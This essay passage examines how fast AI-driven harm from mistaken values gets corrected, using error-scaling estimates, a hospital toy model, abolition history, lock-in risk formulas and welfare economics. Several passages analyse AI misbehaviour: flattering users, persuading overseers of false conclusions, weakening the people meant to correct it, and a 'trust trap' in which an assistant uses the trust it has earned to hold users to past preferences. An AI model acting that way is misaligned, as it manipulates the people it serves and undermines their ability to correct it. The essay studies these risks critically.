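For ordinary mistakes on tests, Fogelson and colleagues report that halving the error rate takes very roughly 90 times as much training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, the error rate would halve in just under two years, so expected harm per action would rise if the harm from each error grew by more than about 43% a year. This calculation combines two papers that were not written to fit together,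 and it assumes that misbehaviour declines as ordinary mistakes do. Misbehaviour may fall faster, because developers train against it directly, or not at all, because a model can keep pursuing a mistaken value more competently as it improves.

Nobody has measured r, and Fogelson and colleagues offer their formula as an example, in one paragraph. Harm per instance might level off, since a model that only gives advice about recipes can do little damage however clever it becomes. But severity can rise without any change in the model, because people start to trust it with more serious matters. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. The same flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing an essay title.

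Improved reliability also encourages people to check less often. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails at each with probability ε, independently of the others. Fogelson and colleagues cite a result that the model completes the whole task half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step raises that length from about 69 steps to about 139, so people can hand over jobs twice as long with the same chance of success. This calculation covers only errors that make the task fail. A mistaken value that doesn't prevent the model from completing the task may affect the work as often as before, while people check the work half as often.

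### How AI could speed up correction

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also replace every copy at once. No slaveholding society had this advantage, because nobody could change the convictions of thousands of planters and merchants in a day.

AI may also help people find and correct mistakes. In the hospital, a system could search every ward's records for patients with untreated pain, assemble the evidence for the doctors and prepare a plan for the board. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools, for reasoning, negotiating and advising on decisions, before the fastest changes begin, and they want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using them.

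If the hospital system makes ten times as many decisions a day, it leaves 1,000 patients a day in pain instead of 100. The nurse probably notices sooner, because she sees ten times as many cases. If she needs to see the same number of cases as before, she notices on day 6 instead of day 60. The table shows patient-days of pain at each stage in four illustrative versions of this example.

| Stage | Original pace | Ten times the pace | Also withdrawn in one day | People also persuaded and deciding ten times faster |
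|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Persuading the doctors | 9,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Waiting for the board | 9,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Carrying out the decision | 12,500 | 125,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 36,500 | 311,000 | 187,000 | 25,000 |

If the system speeds up and the people do not, total harm rises more than eightfold. Withdrawing the software in a day rather than ward by ward over four months saves 124,000 patient-days, but most of the harm happens while people are still arguing and deliberating, and a quick rollback doesn't shorten that stage. If AI also helps them agree and decide ten times faster, the fast system does less total harm before correction than the slow one, even though it makes ten times as many decisions.

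This last case is a serious reply to the worry about speed, and it may well be right for some mistakes, but it depends on several things going well. The tool that searches the records must not share the blind spot, so it can't be another copy of the same model, which would find nothing worth reporting in the infants' records. The doctors must also be right to believe the tool. If it can convince them of a true conclusion in nine days, it could perhaps convince them of a false one just as quickly, and the flattery episode suggests that people may like a model better when it agrees with them. An AI might also weaken the people who are supposed to correct it, which would lower k instead of raising it.

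A rollback also requires someone who controls the copies. Fogelson and colleagues note that developers of cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often match the abilities of expensive proprietary models in less than a year. No company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. But when many different models are in use, they are less likely to all share the same error. Fogelson and colleagues say that whether this variety is protective depends on the threat. If well-behaved systems can defend against the others, how well systems behave on average matters most, but if a single badly misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, having more systems increases the danger.

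Even a company with full control may hesitate to withdraw a system that people depend on. OpenAI spread its rollback over about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. A hospital that had dismissed the staff who used to make these decisions might do more harm in the first week by switching the system off than by leaving it running, so its board would have a legitimate reason to wait.

### A model with the ethics of the eighteenth century

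In a thought experiment from an online discussion of value basins, engineers train a language model on the ethics of the time before 1800 and successfully teach it that slavery is moral. Later they make it far more capable, it begins to reflect on its values, and perhaps it suddenly realizes that what it was taught was wrong. The person who proposed the case compared it to an AI that starts with an ancient Greek belief that the square root of two is a ratio of whole numbers. That AI would learn the proof that it isn't, and one could watch the correction spread through its other beliefs.

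The proposal was about whether models that start from the values of different civilizations would all end up with the same values. But people would presumably have put such a model to work in the meantime. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, ships carried about 80,000 captives a year across the Atlantic. Merchants would have asked the model to plan voyages and price insurance. Planters would have asked it how to get the most work out of a person on the least food, and colonial assemblies would have had it draft their slave codes.

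If the AI's help had increased the slave trade by a tenth and it had reconsidered after five years, about 40,000 more people would have been enslaved and shipped by then. The tenth is illustrative, and modest for a system that worked day and night for every port at once. If, after reconsidering, the AI had persuaded governments to end the trade completely in 1808, it would have spared about 3.3 million people. Judged by the number of captives, even a badly mistaken AI could have been much better than what actually happened, provided it reconsidered early and people listened.

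The model might have reconsidered slavery early. The Germantown protest was already a century old, so the argument against slavery could have been in the training data from the start, and a model that cared about consistency might have found it hard to dismiss. It is more doubtful that people would have listened. Christopher Leslie Brown's account of abolition suggests that many of them already thought slavery was wrong and carried on. The model's paying customers would have been merchants and planters, who would have given low ratings to answers that quoted Quakers. A trial with a small group of them would have shown that they preferred the previous version, and the engineers could then have restored it within a day.

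## Whether the return to good values happens at all

The engineers who restored the slaveholding model could restore it again each time it reconsidered, with its customers' approval. Its mistaken values would then stay in place, however good the arguments against them were. People who hold the endpoint view assume that a system starting inside a value basin will reach good values. But an AI or a society that acts on mistaken values can change the conditions that would have corrected it, unlike a marble, which doesn't change the shape of the bowl it rolls in. A starting point that seemed safely inside the basin may therefore turn out to be outside it.

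### How mistaken action can prevent correction

The most direct way to stop a correction is to kill or silence the people who call for it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Christopher Leslie Brown says that an enslaved person in the Americas who disobeyed might lose an arm or an ear. He finds it extraordinary that there were any rebellions at all. Punishing a few critics warns the rest, so a regime doesn't have to punish them all.

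Killing the victims also removes the witnesses, and a regime can destroy its own records, as the Nazis did. In the hospital, evidence could be lost without anyone intending it. If the system writes the patients' notes and leaves out pain it rates as unimportant, a nurse who searches the notes will find nothing wrong.

People also come to depend on a mistaken practice. Brown accepts a comparison between slavery and fossil fuels. Much of modern life relies on fossil fuels being available, and the European colonies in the Americas relied on slavery in the same way. Moving away from slavery, he says, took unusual imagination and commitment.

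People's sense of what is normal changes too. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it an unalterable fact. Nobody had to persuade them that it was good, because they had grown up with it.

### Permanent harm and permanent error

Harm can be irreversible even when the mistaken value that caused it has been corrected. A patient whose doctors hid a diagnosis can still learn the truth, but nobody can relieve the pain of an infant who has already died. Even if the hospital reforms the next morning, that infant's suffering still counts toward the total harm.

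With lock-in, a mistaken value is never corrected, and this can be terrible even if each harm it causes is reversible. Suppose a government takes a tenth of one group's income for no good reason. It could refund every payment, but if nobody with the power to order a refund will ever want to, the injustice is permanent.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a blog post, uses "lock-in" for any feature of the world, typically a bad one, that stays stable for centuries or longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful people or AIs might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A dictator's values are locked in if he almost certainly won't repent, even though he could. Lock-in in this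 sense is a matter of degree, and people could lock in good values as well as bad ones.

MacAskill argues that some values could last forever even though none have so far, just as a roulette ball bounces around unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Rulers in the past died, and they could not choose the values of the next generation. He thinks artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, could remove both limits. A government could train such a system to enforce a constitution, keep copies in several places, and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have staffed the army and the Politburo with the copies.

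Values could be locked in even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's values precisely might end moral progress.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and most of the technology does not exist. But if he is right, every past correction happened when values were much harder to lock in than they may soon be, so the historical record makes a return to good values look more likely than it is.

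### A calculation of the chance of return

Suppose that a society faces a constant risk h per year that its mistaken values become locked in before it can correct them. The chance that it still returns to good values after T years is

P = exp(−hT).

The chance of return is about 37% whether the risk is 1% a year and correction takes 100 years or the risk is 20% a year and correction takes 5 years, because the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years (hT) is 1 in both cases. The formula spreads the risk evenly over each year. With a single draw at the end of each year, the chance in the 5-year case would be 33%. A shorter interval is therefore no safer if the power that shortens it also raises the yearly risk in proportion.

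The table adds two further cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Risk of lock-in per year | Years until correction | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow society | 1% | 100 | 37% |
| Risk and correction both 20 times faster | 20% | 5 | 37% |
| Risk 20 times higher, correction only 5 times faster | 20% | 20 | 2% |
| Risk doubled, correction 20 times faster | 2% | 5 | 90% |

Nobody knows which row best describes a society with powerful AI. A developer that can withdraw a faulty model in a day may be in the last row for that fault, but a government that uses AI to find and imprison its critics may be in the row above.

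Assuming a constant risk of lock-in may be too pessimistic, since the risk could fall as fewer people hold the mistaken value. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks in proportion to the error, which halves every 50 years as in the earlier toy model. The chance of eventually returning to good values is then about 49%. If the society's activity also grows by 1% a year and the risk grows with it, the chance drops below 8%. If activity grows at least as fast as the error shrinks, lock-in eventually becomes certain, even though values are improving until it happens.

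The risk that mistaken values are never corrected might also rise as a correction gets closer, because people who expect to lose an argument have the most reason to prevent it from being settled. Slaveholders in the American South, for example, seceded after opposition to slavery had become strong.

When the risk of lock-in is substantial, it accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose a system does one unit of harm a year and lock-in would last 10,000 years. A correction after five years limits the harm to five units, but a 63% chance of lock-in before then raises the expected total to about 6,300. Defenders of the endpoint view can fairly say that preventing lock-in matters more than correcting the system a year or two sooner. However, the pace and reach that add to the harm each year may also raise the yearly risk of lock-in. People who ignore the harm because they expect a good outcome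 may therefore be ignoring evidence that the outcome is at risk.

### Whether abolition was bound to happen

Estimating the chance of a return to good values only from societies that corrected themselves can mislead. The abolition of slavery is the most prominent such correction, and scholars disagree about whether it was likely.

Brown says that the question, by its nature, can't be proved either way, but he thinks abolition was very unlikely. Slavery had been normal in societies down to the eighteenth century, and earlier critics had mostly attacked particular abuses. In sixteenth-century Spain, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. The debate led to limits on some kinds of coercion, but it was not a campaign to end slavery everywhere. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview cites the rarity of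 such campaigns as evidence that abolition was not inevitable, since otherwise we would expect several independent movements in different periods, so that others could succeed if one failed.

The best-known economic explanation of British abolition and emancipation comes from the historian Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that slavery supplied capital for the Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrialists then turned against slavery because it no longer served them. According to Brown, most specialists now reject the crudest version, which relies on falling profits, and many economic historians think British slavery would have thrived through the nineteenth century if Parliament had left it alone. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who abandoned slavery because it had stopped paying. He concedes that slavery had become less profitable in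 some places, such as Barbados, and that the connection between industrialization and abolition remains unsettled.

A stronger structural argument comes from a different system of forced labour, serfdom in nineteenth-century Prussia. It is much harder to force a serf to be careful with a machine than to force him to dig. *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labour Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2025) uses county-level data to argue that landowners who had invested in capital such as water mills freed their serfs because free workers took more care and so made the mills more profitable. An earlier version, *Capital-skill complementarity and the emergence of labor emancipation* (Gershman, Ashraf and colleagues, 2017), called the decline of forced labour "an inevitable by-product" of such changes, but the published article claims only that they "partly"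 drove it.

Even if this is right about Prussia, it gives limited comfort. The landowners only needed to learn that free workers were worth more to them, not that serfdom was wrong. That motive wouldn't help beings whose willing effort nobody needs, such as the infants in the hospital or farmed chickens. It might also disappear if machines took over the careful work. Brown adds that people have kept slaves for domination, sex and display as well as for profit, and that enslaved people did much of the administrative work of the Roman Empire. He calls it wishful thinking to suppose people would have stopped exploiting others this way if it had remained legal.

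Brown is equally sceptical of the idea that wealth and education bring more humane values by themselves. Rich European countries built colonial empires after abolishing slavery. He thinks the antislavery movement may have helped to make people more humane. The campaign against whipping slaves, for instance, helped turn people against whipping sailors in the Royal Navy. If he had to defend an economic explanation, he would look to the middle classes, who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves.

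Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises MacAskill, who relies on Brown's research, for crediting abolition to moral campaigners and leaving out revolution, war and the money that governments paid to slaveowners. MacAskill doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. If abolition could come about in several ways, it may have been less fragile than the history of the British campaign suggests. But most of these other ways involve force, so they are weak evidence that societies correct themselves.

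Britain pressed other countries to follow its example, so the abolitions of the nineteenth century are closer to one observation than to a dozen. We can infer little from a single return to good values about how likely it was. Even if the chance had been only 37%, the return would not be surprising. And if it had not happened, most people today would probably see nothing wrong with slavery, and so would not count its survival as a failure.

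### Progress or drift

A more general doubt about moral progress is that we judge the past by our own values, so societies that have come to resemble ours will look as if they have improved. A Spartan or a Virginia planter could use the same method to conclude that we have declined. The return to good values might therefore be an illusion.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) proposes a way to test this doubt. He imagines rating a culture's values on 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. One society might rate racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. Under his Random Walk Theory, these ratings drift in no particular direction, and people approve of whatever values their own culture happens to hold. Under his Arc of History Theory, the ratings move slowly and unevenly towards the correct ones.

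If values follow an arc toward the correct ones, and the correct value on some scale is +0.8, cultures that start near it should stay there or soon come back, and cultures that start at −0.6 should gradually climb, with setbacks. Under a random walk, no value should be especially hard to leave, and any trend in one culture should run the opposite way in another. Schwitzgebel outlines this test but has not carried it out. Researchers would have to survey moral attitudes in many cultures over centuries or even millennia. He hopes for the arc, but he worries that people on a random walk would have the same hope.

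The proposal is valuable because it looks for direction without first assuming that our values are right. Still, a positive result would be hard to interpret. Cultures influence and conquer one another, so a worldwide trend might show only which cultures had the most power to spread their values. Societies could also find a value hard to abandon because the people who benefit from it have entrenched it. The survey could show that moral change has an attractor, but lock-in at a bad value would look the same. And Schwitzgebel is chiefly interested in the attitudes people express, whereas the error in the harm formula concerns what they do.

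Some corrections are easier to defend as improvements because they succeed by the standards of the people who were mistaken. The Germantown Quakers appealed to a rule that Quaker slaveholders already professed. Critics of slavery also disputed the factual claim that slaves were captives from just wars. When a society comes to value honour less and privacy more, it is harder to say whether it has improved or only changed.

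### The Long Reflection and the Long Self-Correction

If a return to good values is possible but uncertain, people might try to protect it. The best-known proposal is the Long Reflection, which Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take a long time to work out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible.

Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that this name makes the problem sound too easy, as if people only needed more time to think. He also complains that calls for an AI pause do not explain how long the pause should last or what it is for. In his view, people are too flawed to be safe builders or overseers of powerful AI, or models for its values. He lists eight flaws:

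1. People have no workable moral framework, since every major theory has serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are at both.
4. Morality in practice is a status game that mostly discourages careful thought.
5. People want power and rank, which not everyone can have, and rarely discuss how this affects their plans.
6. Flattery, clever arguments and hero worship easily manipulate them.
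7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.
8. They underestimate all of this and put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obey people.

Dai thinks these flaws would be hard to fix even with help from AI, so he wants them corrected before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He has hope because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time. This progress may continue if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently, though he does not claim that it will succeed.

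In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replies that he considers the two proposals parts of the same thing and also wants the process to come before superintelligence. He is more optimistic because of the moral progress of the last three thousand years, which a small number of people often achieved in very difficult conditions. He claims that if people remove the traps they could get stuck in and allow enough time, they "should get there". Ideally they would have thousands of years, and at most millions, because a longer delay would lose appreciable fractions of the future. During the reflection, he says, people would put off only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and could still develop narrower tools like theorem provers.

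In terms of the formula, Ord accepts a very large T and relies on a very small h. At a risk of 1% a year, a society would have almost no chance of getting through 5,000 years. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to average about 1 in 47,000 a year. So it makes sense that he wants the traps removed first.

Dai doubts that people can make themselves secure first and correct their values afterwards, because he thinks they will be secure only once the correction is largely finished. They could perhaps protect themselves against other dangers, but their own flaws might still lead them to the wrong values, or overconfidence might make them stop too early. Ord grants that Dai may be right about some of these traps, and that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification. But he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also opposes any formal structure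 for the reflection, partly because a badly designed one could itself be a trap.

Another reader thinks no major improvement in people is necessary. He argues that humanity learns by trial and error and will correct itself as long as its errors are small and slow enough to survive. He says faster correction would "mostly limit the casualties", which he treats as secondary, much as people who hold the endpoint view do. But over thousands of years the casualties could be enormous. If Peter Singer is right about animals, they would include the about 88 trillion land animals slaughtered in a thousand years of farming at the present rate. The Long Reflection would allow people to reform farming sooner than that, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

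Other commenters question whether a long reflection would lead to a definite result. One argues that the result depends on the path, because each new idea affects how people see the next. Someone who reads world history before Western philosophy may interpret the philosophy differently from someone who reads the philosophy first. Slightly different versions of the same process could therefore end in violent disagreement. He suggests that people begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and not pursue any one set of values to the limit.

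A second commenter denies that people have "true values" that could settle the matter. He says that people in unfamiliar situations make up their values as they go, and that several ways of extending their old values may be equally open to them. The first commenter compares true values to the prime factorisation of a very large number. There is only one correct factorisation, even if a person's best method fails to find it and a hypnotist could convince them of a wrong one. A third reader is not persuaded, because a number's factors exist before anyone looks for them, whereas the right values may depend on the process of looking.

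If the sceptics are right, there may be several basins rather than one, and the choice between them may be partly arbitrary. This need not make every outcome acceptable. The first commenter allows that values could develop in many legitimate ways, but thinks a sound process should still reject slavery. If so, people can recognise some harms without knowing exactly where their reflection will end.

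### Feedback between people and AI

The same commenter thinks that society has improved largely because ideas spread among many people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. He warns that if people hand much of their thinking to AI, a few very prolific systems could come to dominate this exchange. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how that might lock false beliefs in place, as AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn again from what those people say.

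In the mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity. The measurements contain random errors, but anyone working alone would get ever closer to the truth. Everyone also consults the same AI, which bases its opinion on theirs. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own opinion twice and report more confidence than they should, and the AI passes this confidence on to everyone else.

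Whether everyone converges on the truth depends on the number of people, n, the weight λ₁ that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives to the AI's. If n·λ₁·λ₂ is at most 1, they all converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability that they do is zero. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group settles on a wrong answer with growing confidence. Above the threshold, every round multiplies the false confidence, while each measurement adds only a fixed amount of evidence, so the early errors outweigh everything people learn later.

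The model leaves out fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. Qiu and colleagues say both could pull people away from lock-in. People also tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large population alone does not put a society over the threshold. The result applies to values only if people can get evidence about them.

Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who, unknown to the others, had learned everything from them. On all four topics, one of which was whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's views converged near one extreme. This shows how lock-in could happen, but the simulated people had no new evidence.

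Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is more mixed. They analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models, and measured how diverse the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downwards. Most other influences change gradually, so these abrupt turns suggest that the new versions contributed. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six tests pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. The subjects people raise with a chatbot are also only indirect evidence of what they believe, and people may become more alike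 because they have learned something true.

An AI could also prevent a moral correction by holding people to their past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant earns a user's trust by closely matching their recorded preferences, gains more influence as a result, and then uses that influence to hold the user to those preferences. If the assistant also flatters the user, they may never notice a reason to overrule it.

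These effects may be avoidable. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments in which groups made up only of AI models lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and models kept a better balance. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a remedy for double-counting. Models were trained to take account of where a report originally came from, so that a rumour repeated by three people does not count as three pieces of evidence. In exchanges with simulated people, this reduced drift and related errors by 65% to 91% on average, depending on the measure and the model.

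*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that nobody has yet studied the whole loop, in which AI makes people's behaviour more uniform and developers then train the next models on that behaviour. Such a study would need a record of how people think without AI, and the paper questions whether one still exists.

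## Comparing paths that end with the same values

Suppose that lock-in never happens, and that two societies with different mistaken values both return to the same good ones. Until they do, each year's harm is how much worse the world is than it would have been with good values. For example, path A might do 10 units of harm a year for 100 years, or 1,000 in all, while path B does 400 units a year for 5 years, or 2,000 in all. Path B then does twice as much harm even though it reaches good values 95 years sooner.

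The claim that A is better needs an argument, even if it seems obvious. If the future has no end, some respectable ways of adding up value don't imply it, and those that do also limit how much the difference between the paths can matter.

### Averages and infinite totals

One common way to evaluate an endless future is by how good an average year is in the long run. Over the first 10,000 years, the average shortfall is 0.1 units a year on path A and 0.2 on path B. Over a million years, it is 0.001 and 0.002. Both averages keep falling towards zero, so they are equal in the long run, and would be even if B's five years had done a billion units of harm.

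The long-run average is close to the endpoint view in mathematical form. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives the standard criticism that the long-run average ignores improvements in any finite number of periods. In one of his examples, two streams of rewards both alternate between 0 and 2 forever, but one begins with an extra reward. However large that reward is, the streams have the same long-run average, so the average gives no reason to choose the stream with the extra reward.

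If we add up the value of each year instead of averaging it, and a world with good values is worth 1,000 units a year for ever, both paths have an infinite total. Nobody can rank two infinite totals, as HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains.

The difference between the paths is finite, however, if one subtracts year by year before adding. For the first 5 years A is better by 390 units a year, a total of 1,950. For the next 95 years B is better by 10 units a year, a total of 950. After that the two worlds are equally good. The net difference is 1,000 units in A's favour, which equals the gap in accumulated harm.

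This assumes that the two worlds are equally good once their values are the same. A society that returns to good values can still be left with ruined land or gaps in its knowledge. If path B caused a permanent loss of even 0.1 units a year, the total gap between the paths would grow without limit.

### Ramsey's shortfall from bliss

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey compared endless futures in much this way. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyment less weight than earlier enjoyment, so the total he had to consider was infinite.

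His solution was to measure down from the top. He assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that a community can reach, or at least approach, and called it bliss. He then added up the amount by which actual enjoyment falls short of it:

D = ∫₀^∞ (bliss − U(t)) dt

U(t) is enjoyment at time t minus the unpleasantness of work. D is finite if the community reaches bliss or approaches it fast enough, and the best plan minimizes D. If we take bliss to be the world with good values, D is the accumulated harm.

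A community that saves more will reach bliss sooner but enjoy less in the meantime. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a simple way to find the balance. Suppose a family that saves £300 a year saves one pound less this year. Everything afterwards happens a three-hundredth of a year later, so the family has that much less time in bliss and that much more at its present level of enjoyment. It should spend the pound only if the pound brings at least as much enjoyment as the delay takes away.

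In Ramsey's illustrative figures, bliss is 8 units a year, and a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it. Living on the other £200 gives the family 3 units a year, 5 short of bliss. Spending one more pound would delay bliss by about 1/300 of a year and so lose the family 5/300, or a sixtieth, of a unit, which is also what spending the pound would add.

Keynes's argument applies to moral correction too. Postponing a whole correction by a year adds a year of harm at the present rate, however long the good world lasts afterwards. That is 10 units at the start of path A and 400 at the start of path B.

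Ramsey wrote that a plan that reaches or approaches bliss is infinitely more desirable than one that does neither, because the second leaves the community with an infinite total shortfall. The size of the shortfall matters when choosing among plans that reach or approach bliss.

### Overtaking

Ramsey's method needs a best attainable state and a shortfall from it that shrinks quickly enough. In 1965 the economists Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi developed a rule that needs neither condition, now called the overtaking criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives von Weizsäcker's version, which compares running totals and so avoids calculating an infinite sum. One stream of well-being is superior to another if, after some date, its running total is always at least as large.

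By this criterion, A is better than B. After 5 years, A has done 50 units of harm and B has done 2,000. After 100 years, A has done 1,000 and B has done 2,000, and neither total changes after that.

The criterion gives no answer if the two streams keep overtaking each other. If the extra reward in Jonsson's example is 1.5, the stream without it is ahead by 0.5 after every odd-numbered period and behind by 1.5 after every even-numbered one. A refinement called average overtaking averages these leads to get −0.5, and so favours the stream with the extra reward. The same problem could arise when comparing two societies whose values swung back and forth forever, but not two whose values settle.

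### Gain and bias

Mathematicians who study repeated decisions separate the end from the path in the same way. In a Markov decision process, the action an agent chooses in each state affects both its reward and which state it is likely to reach next. A policy is a rule for choosing those actions. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) define a policy's gain as its long-run average reward, and its bias as the total reward it collects above or below that average.

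If we count each unit of harm as a reward of −1, paths A and B both have a gain of 0. Their biases are −1,000 and −2,000, so the difference in bias is the gap in accumulated harm. The effect of this gap on the average reward shrinks toward zero as the number of steps, T, grows. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves that the average reward over T steps differs from the gain by at most a fixed amount divided by T, where the fixed amount depends only on how much the bias varies between starting states.

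Engineers have practical reasons to care about bias. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a small environment in which every policy has a gain of −1, so an agent trained only to maximize gain could learn any of them. The paper's method maximizes gain first and then maximizes bias among policies with equal gain. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes gain and bias as the first two in a longer series of tests, where a policy that passes a later test must also pass the earlier ones.

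### When one end is slightly better

Now suppose path B leads to a slightly better world than path A, worth an extra 0.1 units a year, or a hundredth of the yearly harm on path A. This extra value makes up B's deficit of 1,000 units after 10,000 years, and B stays ahead from then on. B is now better by both the overtaking criterion and the long-run average.

If the advantage were only 0.001 units a year, B would take a million years to make up for its extra harm, but after that it would be better overall. With an endless future and no discounting, any lasting difference between two ends outweighs any finite difference in the harm done on the way. The accumulated harm therefore determines which path is better only if their ends are equally good.

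People who hold the endpoint view may reply that accumulated harm is then only a tiebreaker. In a way it is, but ties are to be expected within a value basin.

In practice, it is hard to know that two ends are exactly equal. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies. The first has an early reward of 3 and earns 2 units per step in the long run. The second has no early reward and earns 2 + θ per step in the long run, where θ is a small unknown number. If θ is even slightly above zero, the second policy is better. If θ is exactly zero, the first is better because of its early reward. No statistical test can establish that θ is exactly zero.

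Boone and Tuynman treat policies as tied until the data rule out a tie, and choose between them by their early rewards. The margin for a tie narrows as data accumulate, so the probability of recommending the wrong policy falls towards zero, although it may never be possible to certify that the recommendation is right.

By similar reasoning, people who cannot tell whether A or B leads to the better world should prefer A, because they can see that B does more harm on the way. But a society may not be able to revise its choice later, as Boone and Tuynman's agent can. If the future is very long, even weak evidence that B leads to the better world could outweigh 1,000 units of harm.

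### Discounting and a finite future

B's better end makes up for the harm only if humanity lasts at least another 10,000 years and those years count in full. Over 5,000 years, it recovers about 500 units, so A is still the better path. Over a million years, it adds about 100,000 units.

Discounting changes the comparison even if the future is endless. At a discount rate δ, a harm or benefit t years from now is multiplied by exp(−δt). The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the rates at which the economists William Cline, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus discounted well-being in their work on climate change. The table applies those rates to the illustrative paths.

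| Discount rate per year | Harm on path A | Harm on path B | Value of B's better end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cline) | 1,000 | 2,000 | no limit |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 952 | 1,995 | about 100 |
| 3% (Nordhaus) | 317 | 1,857 | about 3 |

Even at Stern's discount rate, B's total never catches up. Its better end would have to add more than 1,000 units, but it adds about 100 because value in the distant centuries is discounted so heavily. B has the higher total only at discount rates below about 0.01% a year.

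Discounting also makes slow corrections look better, because much of their harm comes late. B does twice as much harm as A without discounting, but almost six times as much at a discount rate of 3% a year. Someone who applied that rate in 1700 would have given the enslavement of a person in 1800 a twentieth of the weight of the same wrong in 1700. It is hard to think of a good reason for that. Ramsey blamed discounting on a weak imagination.

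A better reason to give the distant future less weight is that it may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a calculation of expected well-being, a yearly risk of extinction works like a discount rate. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 every year forever, the figures in the Stern row apply, even without assuming that later people matter less. But the risk may not stay constant. A 2% chance that humanity becomes safe enough to last a million years would alone make B's better end worth about 2,000 expected units, twice what B needs.

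Refusing to discount is also a problem, because a rule that lets tiny lasting gains outweigh any temporary loss can require people alive now to give up almost everything. Ramsey admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia calculates that in a very simple economy where investments return 5% a year, Nordhaus's assumptions imply saving 40% of output, while Stern's, which differ only in the discount rate, imply saving 98%.

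Equal treatment of all generations also faces a mathematical objection. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that it conflicts with two modest demands on any numerical score for endless futures: the score should rise if some generation becomes better off and none becomes worse off, and very similar futures should get similar scores. Anyone who won't discount must therefore do without a score that meets both demands. The overtaking criterion does without one and can still rank A and B, though it leaves some other pairs of futures unranked.

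### Waiting before acting

If a system's values are improving anyway, one way to reduce the harm is to wait before using it. Suppose that each action brings a benefit b and does harm e(t), where t is the number of years from now. Acting is worthwhile once e(t) falls below b. As an illustration, let the harm start at 4b and halve every 10 years:

e(t) = 4b · 2^(−t/10)

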